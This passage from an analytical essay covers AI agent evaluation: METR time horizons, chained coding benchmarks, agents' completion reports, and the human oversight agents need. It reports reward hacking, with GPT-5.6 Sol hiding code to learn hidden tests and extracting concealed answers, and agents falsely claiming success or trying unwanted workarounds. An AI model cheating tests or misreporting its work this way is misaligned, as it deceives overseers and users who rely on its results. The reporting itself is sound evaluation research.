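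METR first times people on the tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to work as fast as they can under roughly the same conditions as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give five. METR uses estimates for tasks that nobody has completed under timed conditions.

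An agent then makes several attempts at each of about 230 tasks, which range from a second to more than 20 hours. In a technical note of March 2026, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results. For a task of length t, the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

METR estimates a horizon h and a slope β for each agent. The horizon is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success, and the slope determines how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and a slope of 1, an agent would solve 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. With the same horizon and a slope of 0.6, it would solve about 70% and 30%.

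METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Similar tasks get less weight, so a family of nine similar tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones. To calculate a confidence interval, it repeats the fit many times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts.

On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight hours to sixteen. This suits time horizons, which have grown by doubling, and lets one scale cover both models that managed a few minutes of work and models that manage a day.

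### The record

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, moved to a different harness, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of the results in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
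| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Older models' time horizons were shorter on the new suite than on the original, and newer models' were longer, so measured growth was faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. These differences don't reflect any change in the models. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones. The new harness had a smaller effect but mattered for individual models. On the same original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes in the old harness and 164 in the new one, though both estimates have wide confidence intervals.

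Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with a horizon of 14.5 hours and an interval from 6 to 98 hours, the news site Aigazine reported. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made all the curves slightly too flat. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6 fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Malo and colleagues give 17.4 hours as the largest estimate in the series, for a model released in April 2026, and report that METR no longer actively updates the series. In their own fit, which leaves out values above 16 hours, the horizon has doubled every 129 days since 2023.

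Opus 4.6 is a good test of how firm these numbers are, because METR analysed its results in several defensible ways:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the lengths | 5 h 20 min |

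In the second row, a better record on short tasks counterintuitively shortens the agent's horizon by three hours. This happens because the standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there have a large effect on the fit. They flatten the curve, which then falls to 50% at a longer task length. There are no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve at the other end.

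The task lengths are approximate. About 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks in such a set are probably too high on average, because a task is more likely to be counted among the longest if its length was overestimated. Most of these lengths are also based only on estimates, since METR had timed people on just 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

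Removing the public tasks lowers the estimate, mainly because of a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Those problems raised the estimate by almost five hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorized answers.

The trend in time horizons is much more certain than any single estimate. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, or about six and a half doublings. If Opus 4.5's true horizon were half that, there would still have been five and a half. One of the researchers behind the method makes this point in a January note on its limits (METR, 2026), and admits to having no idea whether Opus 4.5's "true" horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

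### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

Someone who wants to hand over work will care more about the length of task an agent completes four times out of five. It is tempting to derive this from the 50% horizon by assuming that the agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work (measured, as before, in human time). With a constant failure rate λ, the probability of getting through a task of length t is e^(−λt), which gives:

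- 50% horizon = ln 2 / λ = 0.693 / λ
- 80% horizon = ln 1.25 / λ = 0.223 / λ

If an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task, its 80% time horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon, whatever the rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, so its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, but the published estimate was 27 minutes.

A mixture of tasks that suit the agent and tasks that don't would produce such a gap. Suppose that the agent's chance of success halves with every 18 hours of task length in 60% of tasks, and with every 30 minutes in the other 40%. Among 28-minute tasks, it solves about 98% of the first kind and 52% of the second, for an average of 80%. Among 289-minute tasks, it solves 83% of the first kind and practically none of the second, for an average of 50%. I chose these numbers to match Opus 4.5's two horizons, but other mixtures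 would also fit.

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% time horizon on the original suite was in the middle of that range, but it succeeded about half the time on only a minority of the individual tasks. Running the agent again therefore helps with tasks in the mixed group but not with those it always fails.

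Part of the gap comes from the curve, though. The formula has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon follows from the same h and β as the 50% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Anything that flattens the curve therefore widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. An agent's 80% horizon can even fall when the agent gets better at very long tasks, as METR acknowledges. When METR counted all tasks under 15 minutes as solved, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Errors in the task lengths also tend to lower the 80% horizon. Opus 4.5's figure of 27 minutes is thus probably too low, but even doubling it would leave it well short of 93 minutes. The gap is proportionally smaller for the model at the top of the series, whose horizons are 17.4 and 3.1 hours, a ratio of 0.18.

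The method cannot measure time horizons at higher levels of reliability. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. If the share of broken tasks were as high as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro, even an 80% horizon would mean little.

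### GPT-5.6 Sol and the end of the scale

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and arrived at three very different horizons:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Discarded | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Counted as successes | over 270 h | none given |

METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same basic harness, although it notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat.

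Counting cheats as failures assumes that the agent would have failed without the shortcut, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a model this strong. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, shows that the remaining data hardly constrain the curve.

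METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, but this could not be settled with its own benchmark, so it relied on weaker and partly private evidence, namely the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared. More tasks that take several days would help, but they are expensive to write and to time, and longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to find a loophole.

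### What a 16-hour horizon does not mean

Even where it is accurate, a time horizon of sixteen hours doesn't show that an agent can take over two working days of someone's job.

A sixteen-hour time horizon means that the agent has an even chance of succeeding at tasks of that length. A manager who hands over ten such tasks can expect about five good results and has to check which ones they are. For work where errors are costly or hard to spot, METR's note on limits suggests that an agent may need a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth using at all. The sixteen hours is how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

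The human times also come from people who are new to the task, whom METR compares to a new employee or a freelancer who has never seen the project. A programmer who has maintained Django for years would fix the username bug in a few minutes, while a newcomer might spend an hour finding the right file. An experienced employee may therefore need much less than two working days to finish a task that takes a newcomer sixteen hours.

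The tasks are also unusually tidy. Each is self-contained, with a clear description and a result that a program can check, and none involves interacting with other people. Most jobs consist largely of work that is less clearly defined, harder to check, and dependent on other people. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. Time horizons can also be far shorter outside software.

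Even within software, the time a task takes a human only imperfectly predicts how hard it is for an agent. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer. The METR researcher who mentions this result has no explanation for it.

A longer horizon does not reduce the remaining human work in proportion, either. An agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes longer to fix. To estimate how much labour an agent saves, METR would need to record how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and coding by hand during real work. Benchmarks that run without people don't measure any of this.

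## Why agents fail on long chains of dependent work

Time horizons show that agents fail more often as tasks get longer, but not why. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes. First, a longer task usually has more steps, and each is another chance to fail even if none is harder. Second, the steps themselves may be harder. Third, the agent's own earlier work may get in the way, for example because it left a bug in the code or filled the context window with old output.

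The two causes also have different remedies. Agents that fail only because there are more steps need to make fewer mistakes per step, but if one mistake spoils the steps after it, catching it early prevents several later failures.

The number of steps in a task doesn't show how much they depend on each other. Renaming a hundred variables takes many steps, but a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. Changing a database schema, then the code that reads it, then the interface and finally the app takes only four steps, but each builds on the one before.

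### What compounding alone predicts

Suppose a task requires four repairs, and an agent succeeds at each one 80% of the time when evaluators test the repairs separately. If the outcomes are independent, the agent will complete all four in 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of attempts. Failures on individual repairs are therefore enough to explain a 41% success rate on the whole task, but a rate of 10% would be a sign that the agent has special trouble with long work.

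Peng and colleagues turn this comparison into a measure. The expected success rate, which they call the product baseline, is

expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where qᵢ is the agent's chance of passing stage i when it starts from a state in which all earlier stages are already complete. The horizon residual compares this with what happens when the agent does the whole task in one go:

horizon residual = ln(expected success / observed success)

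For the four repairs, the residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10), about 1.41, so the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. A residual of zero means the prediction was right, and a negative one means the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it went back and fixed its own mistakes.

Evaluators can also split the residual by stage. In the example, the four repairs might contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, so the third has the largest gap. But the fault may have arisen earlier, for example if the first repair's tests missed a defect. A long transcript may also have distracted the model, or the clean starting state used to measure q₃ may have revealed where to look. To distinguish these causes, an experimenter has to change one thing at a time, such as clearing the history while keeping the code unchanged.

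Without such an experiment, even a striking difference is hard to interpret. On a set of very long software tasks that Peng and colleagues cite, none of the 71 attempts that used compaction passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compaction may have hurt these attempts, or attempts that were already going badly may have run long enough to need it.

The residual also doesn't measure the damage that the first failure does to later stages when every stage has to pass for the task to count as solved. The task has already failed by then, so later failures cannot lower the score further. Measuring that damage requires scores for the individual steps.

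### The same bugs from a clean and an inherited codebase

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) links 304 real bug fixes from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, nearly all of them three bugs long, in which the fixes touch some of the same code. In one mode, the agent starts each bug from a repository that already contains the human fixes for the earlier ones. In another, the repository contains the agent's own earlier patches instead. Seven models, each tested with three ways of managing context, solved an average of 58.9% of the bugs when starting from the human fixes and 36.5% when starting from their own patches. All 21 combinations of model and context method did worse when starting from their own patches.

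When Claude Opus 4.7 started each bug from the correct state, it solved 60% of first bugs, 68% of second bugs and 72% of third bugs, so the later bugs were not harder. When it inherited its own changes, it solved 60%, 38% and 24%. This is the clearest evidence that agents' earlier work can harm their later work. However, Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which a test model had solved more than half of the bugs from a correct state, so in an ordinary stream of bugs, more of the failures would come from the difficulty of the bugs.

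Of 663 failures on second and third bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same agent solved when it started from the correct state. Chance explains some of these, since an agent that solves a bug 60% of the time can easily pass once and fail once. Where the researchers could trace the problem to a single shared file, the agent had changed too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much. In the medical-imaging library MONAI, for example, a human fix changed five files, but the agent edited only the two that the issue named. In a later patch, the agent edited the right file correctly, but the patch failed because it relied on the missing changes.

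Agents that kept their conversation from one bug to the next averaged 36.9%, barely better than agents that didn't, although GPT-5.5 gained almost five points. For most of the models, the problem was probably the state of the code rather than forgotten information.

By contrast, the share of chains in which the agent solved every bug fell only from 20.0% to 17.0%. The 20.0% serves as an expected success rate, because the agent attempted each bug separately from a correct state. The horizon residual is therefore ln(20.0 / 17.0), or 0.16. This is small given that the same change reduced agents' individual fixes by more than a third. The blind spot explains the difference, since most of the lost fixes were in chains that had already failed. The small residual also suggests that when an agent's earlier fixes passed, it could build on them almost as well as on human ones.

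*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) used 280 chains of 20 requests to compare agents' success when building on human-written code, on agent-written code that had passed hidden tests, and on agent-written code with a mistake that nobody had pointed out. Agents' success rate was about one percentage point lower on average when they built on agent-written code that had passed than when they built on human-written code. After an undetected mistake, they failed the next request 18 points more often. Part of that increase arose because harder requests tended to follow mistakes, but agents failed the same requests 9 to 19 points less often when they started from human-written code.

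The headline comparison is less informative. The ten models completed an average of 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of chains. If each of twenty requests had a 95% chance of success, all twenty would succeed about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), which is close to the 39% of chains in which every request passed immediately and nothing broke later. The 51% is higher because it counts any chain whose final code passes, including those the agent repaired along the way. Ordinary compounding could therefore explain the failure of whole chains. The effect of chaining is clearer in the individual requests, of which the models completed only 66% to 84% within a chain, compared with an average of 95% when taken one at a time.

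### New features and old code

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer work by reorganizing the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of new functionality. The agent works on a single codebase throughout a project, and each milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted the milestones it depends on. When agents attempted each milestone separately, starting from the project's own code, they scored about 80% or higher. When they had to build on their own earlier work, the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% on separate milestones to 21.1% in continuous work.

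These scores are not success rates. For each milestone, Deng and colleagues calculate two quantities and combine them:

- recall = new tests fixed / new tests required
- precision = (new tests fixed + 1) / (new tests fixed + old tests broken + 1)
- score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An average milestone has about 17 new tests and more than 6,200 old ones. If an agent passes all 17 new tests but breaks 100 old ones with one bad edit to shared code, its recall is 100%, its precision is 18/118, or 15%, and its score is 26%. A single mistake in an otherwise complete feature can therefore cause a low score. Under the stricter rule that every test must pass, no agent completed more than 13.37% of the milestones in continuous work.

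As the projects went on, agents added new features at a nearly steady rate, but damage to existing features accumulated. This suggests they could still write new code but had trouble protecting what already worked. Nobody has combined the separate scores into a prediction for each chain of milestones, so the fall from 80% to 38% is not a horizon residual.

An agent can also make later work harder without breaking anything. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), an agent starts with an empty folder and extends its own program through three to eight checkpoints. One problem asks for a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add other programming languages and searches by code structure. The instructions describe only what the program should do, leaving the design to the agent. An agent that writes rules for Python into every part of the tool will have to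 rewrite them when the other languages are added.

No model completed any of the 36 problems. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the 196 checkpoints. It passed 28.1% when tests carried over from earlier checkpoints were excluded. So at almost half of the checkpoints where its new work was right, it failed a test of an older requirement.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured erosion, the extent to which complexity is concentrated in a few large functions. Each function gets a weight equal to the number of independent paths through it times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 30 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with 3 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a weight of 300 and the small ones have a combined weight of 150, so erosion is 300/450,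 or 67%.

The agents' programs averaged 68%, compared with 34% for 473 human-written Python repositories. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the human projects. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240. The comparison with human code is imperfect, because the repositories include large, mature projects, and commits and checkpoints represent different amounts of work. The experiment also doesn't show that erosion caused later failures, because the agents never attempted a checkpoint from clean code. But the cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, which is consistent with the code getting harder to change.

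### Sixty-nine projects of several steps each

The steps in *Multi-step SWE* are much larger, each with a time limit of two to four hours. The benchmark has 69 tasks with 574 steps in total, between 5 and 15 per task. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and then updates it version by version to 5.5. In others, it moves an old website to newer software, adds the features of a project's successive releases, or speeds up a library one part at a time. Each step starts from the agent's own code, and the project continues even if a step fails.

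Nine models made four attempts at each task. A task counts as solved only if every step earns full credit.

| Model | Steps passed | Tasks solved, per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% | 31.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 10.1% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.7% | 10.1% | 21.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% | 15.9% |
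| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.8% | 6.5% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 24.4% | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 22.1% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.9% | 1.4% | 2.9% |

Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of steps when they had passed the previous step, and 14.1% when they had failed it.

The same figures could arise even if a failed step had no effect on the next one. Suppose the agent has a 77% chance of passing each step in three-eighths of the attempts, and a 5% chance in the rest, which involve harder tasks or weaker models. Agents would still pass about 70% of the steps that follow a pass and 14% of those that follow a failure, because an attempt with a failed step is probably one of those with the lower chance.

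The gap between Opus 5.5's success rates of 56.8% on steps and 18.5% on tasks needs careful interpretation for a similar reason. If the model had an independent 56.8% chance of passing each step, it would solve only about 1% of tasks with eight steps, the median length. Its successes must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks. The gap is not a true horizon residual either, because the 56.8% comes from steps that started from the agent's own code.

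Some steps are also harder than others. One task has agents update a program through 14 versions of the rules of Ethereum, a blockchain. Between 13 and 16 of the 36 attempts passed each of the first seven steps, but 3 to 6 passed each of the last three, which introduce new cryptography and other features. Most verifiers also retest earlier behaviour, so an agent that leaves an old fault in place may fail the next step even if it does the new work well.

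Full credit is also hard to get. In tasks about speed, the agent's code has to run faster than the developers' reference solution. Of the steps that failed in these tasks, 88.2% produced correct output but ran too slowly. The code was often still several times faster than the original, and many users would be glad to have it.

Given the results of Jin and colleagues and of Cuadron and Gupta, damage inherited from earlier steps probably explains part of the gap between 70.2% and 14.1%, but nobody yet knows how much. The benchmark's developers plan to add an experiment that starts each step from a correct solution to the earlier ones.

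### How the failed steps ended

Agents in *Multi-step SWE* rarely ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit, and six of the nine models typically stopped with more than an hour left. Each model spent about as long on attempts that passed a step as on attempts that failed it, so the failures were not simply due to spending less time.

To find out why agents stopped, the developers had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 2,157 final reports without telling it whether each step had passed. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no shortcomings. In another 26%, it stopped despite reporting a failing check or missing feature. It cited lack of time as the reason in 3%, and left no report in the remaining 19%.

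A clean report was weak evidence of success. Steps with a clean report still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Reports from Claude Opus 5.5 were more informative. Its steps failed 26% of the time after a clean report, compared with 43% overall.

Many agents had tested their work, but against their own reading of the instructions. An agent working on a mail server put a command's arguments in the wrong order because a test it had written expected that order, although the standard in its workspace specified a different one. In a web page layout task, Claude Fable 5.1 passed all the public tests but got the size of certain elements wrong. The public tests had two cases on the relevant feature, and the hidden tests had 22.

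In other runs, the agent saw the evidence and dismissed it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed a "not a number" result where the documentation specified zero, accepted it because the older code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. During a move to a newer version of Python, Fable 5.1 judged 11 functions acceptable even though its own checking tool had flagged them.

Among runs that attempted the same steps, those that passed used an independent oracle more often than those that failed. On a task about encrypted connections, Opus 5.5 found an established conformance suite among the available packages, built it, and fixed the bugs it revealed. A failing run by Gemini 4 Argon on the same task tested against only one existing program. In another task, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library without being asked and changed how the website answered two requests. A different run made the same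 upgrade, compared the result with the original site, and undid the upgrade. These cases were selected, and agents that look for an oracle may be better in other ways, so the cases don't show how many failures an oracle would have prevented.

False reports also occur in shorter work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a report that claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, it attributes 75.8% of failures to false claims of success. These claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents declared success after little exploration. *Characterizing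 and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a report can misdescribe what the agent saw or did even when the task succeeds.

### Remedies with measured effects

Agents can recover from some failures if they are told that their work failed. When an agent's submission failed the hidden tests, Cuadron and Gupta told it only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to fix the work. This raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points across models and was statistically clear for seven of the ten. After an agent had fixed a mistake, it failed the next request no more often than when the code had been correct all along. Restarting from the same code without the message did not help.

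The repairs also increased the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point, by 3 to 9 percentage points. Repeating the message brought diminishing returns. Two models fixed about 30% of their mistakes after one message and 54% to 59% after eight. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of rejection without details.

Forcing agents to recheck correct work rarely broke it. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct submissions at random, about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds left the work passing. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the completion rate by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit of warnings about real errors.

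Asking another model to review the work is a poor substitute for a real test. The ten models correctly judged whether a finished implementation was correct 53% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. Seven of them accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The false-success study suggests this is partly because model judges tend to take confident closing statements and long sequences of actions as signs that the work is done. A reviewer that ran the program, or had a specification to compare it with, might do better.

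Asking for cleaner code from the start has mixed effects. Orlanski and colleagues gave agents a list of bad habits to avoid, and GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 49% to 21%. But it also passed every test at fewer checkpoints, 9.2% instead of 14.8%. For most models, the code started out better but still deteriorated as the project went on.

Besides stopping too early, agents can fail by continuing when they should stop and ask for help. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took solvable repair tasks and added obstacles that only outside help could remove. Agents usually had evidence of the obstacle within a few steps, yet they kept trying, attempted unwanted workarounds or claimed success. Giving them a tool for requesting help reduced the share of runs that used up their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. For models that ignored the tool, adding a separate monitor nearly tripled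 the success rate once the obstacle was removed.

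## What people still supply

The outside help that agents needed in *Knowing When to Stop* is part of the support that people give every agent. Benchmarks mostly hide this support because their designers did the work beforehand. For each SWE-bench task, someone had already found a bug worth fixing, described it and written the tests.

Even an ordinary feature request requires a lot from people. Suppose a small company runs a booking website built with Django, and some customers ask for a way to change their usernames. The code amounts to a form, a database update and a few tests. But someone has to decide whether to offer the feature, say how it should work, give the agent a copy of the site, and provide a way to check the result. Someone also has to limit what the agent may touch, answer its questions, stop it if it goes wrong, review the change, and take responsibility for it if a customer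 complains.

### Deciding what to build

The feature may not be worth having. If only a few customers a year ask to rename their accounts, support staff can do it by hand, and the company avoids giving customers a new way to impersonate one another. An agent told to build the feature has little reason to consider this, and the repository doesn't show how many customers have asked.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how employees progress from fixing a broken export button, to finding out why a network is slow, to deciding what a team should build next quarter. It reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but is still far behind them at choosing goals.

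In practice, people also make most of the planning decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged whether the user or Claude had made each one. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). This doesn't show that Claude would have planned badly, since people may make a decision themselves because they care about the outcome.

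Once the company has chosen the feature, it has to specify details such as whether another customer can take a username that someone has given up, and whether links to the old profile still work. If nobody specifies these, the agent has to choose. If it makes old names available at once, a stranger could register one and receive messages meant for its previous owner, even though the form works and passes all its tests.

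Fuller instructions more than doubled Claude Opus 5's score on *Lolbench*, although they also supplied part of the design. Users who understand the problem also get more out of the same agent. In the study of 400,000 sessions, a model rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they framed their requests, what they asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and an expert's to about twelve. Much of this gap reflects other differences between the sessions. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale added 9% more actions. Over four steps, that comes to about 41%, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

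Users with more expertise also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user achieved the goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices met this standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

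A background in programming mattered less. People in software jobs had verified success in 34% of sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for everyone else. Someone who knows how the company handles bookings and accounts may direct the username feature about as well as a programmer. But the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts, so a user may look more expert because the session went well.

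### A place to work and written guidance

To build the feature, the agent needs a copy of the website that it can run, a database with realistic accounts, and a test login for the service that sends confirmation emails. Without the accounts, it may never discover that old invoices identify customers by username. Without the login, it cannot check that the emails arrive.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI whose engineers spent most of their time on such preparation. Their rule was that people would write no code. Over five months, three engineers, later seven, directed Codex as it wrote about a million lines, including the tests and internal tools. Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but nobody built the product by hand for comparison.

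("Harness engineering" covers more than the harness itself, because it includes the documentation and checks inside the repository.)

Progress was slow at first because Codex lacked tools and a clear structure to work in. When it failed, the engineers asked what was missing and had Codex build that. They set up each change to run in its own copy of the application and connected Codex to a browser so it could click through the interface. They also gave it access to logs and performance measurements. An instruction such as "make the service start in under 800 milliseconds" then became practical, because Codex could measure the result.

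Codex also could not use knowledge that existed only in chat threads or people's heads, so the engineers wrote it down. They first put everything into one large `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions that goes into the model's context. The file took up context needed for the task and the code, went out of date, and was hard to check automatically. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents, plans and specifications. Automated checks verify that these documents are current and properly linked, and an agent regularly looks for outdated ones and proposes corrections.

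The team turned some rules into linters, programs that check code for violations, and wrote error messages that include instructions for fixing the problem. Lopopolo explains in a talk, summarized in AI Engineer's *Harness Engineering*, that too many rules in the first prompt can overwhelm an agent, and that compaction may later remove them. A failed check gives the agent the rule when it needs it. If the booking company wants a record of every account change, a linter that rejects code for changing an account without recording it is more dependable than an instruction the agent read three hours earlier.

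Lopopolo's account doesn't compare the long and short files on the same tasks, so it can't show how much the change helped. Orlanski and colleagues did test written guidance, and found that their list of bad habits to avoid made GPT-5.5's code cleaner but less often correct.

### Something to check the result against

The website's existing tests would catch a change that stopped customers from logging in. They don't cover who may take an old username, because nobody had decided that when the tests were written. The agent can add a test, but it will contain the same guess as the code. In the Bun port, the agent could check the original program to answer such questions, but a new feature has no earlier version to check.

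Cuadron and Gupta found that an agent's own tests barely lowered the chance of an undetected mistake, even when the specification was clear. If nobody else checks the work, mistakes accumulate. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.8% of requests when no earlier request had failed, but only 61.1% when three or more had. For Opus 5.5, the figures were 96.5% and 78.1%. Some of this decline may come from harder projects, where earlier failures are also more common.

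### Permission to act

The agent also needs limits on what it may do with its access. Coding agents traditionally asked for approval before running a command, but this stops working once the user approves everything by habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, but the same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

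A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts, and almost half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance. Most of those rules are broad enough to let the agent run practically any command.

Auto mode replaces most manual approvals with a classifier, a model that examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans.

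To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The results were:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

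The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, while the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943, so the testers added almost nothing. They also became less careful during a session, rejecting about 17% of the commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so the study probably understates how careful people are with their own files. Anthropic also ran the comparison on real sessions of its own product. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

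Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but points out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. For the username feature, the company could let the classifier handle commands on the test copy and require a person's approval for anything that touches real accounts.

### Questions, interruptions and longer runs

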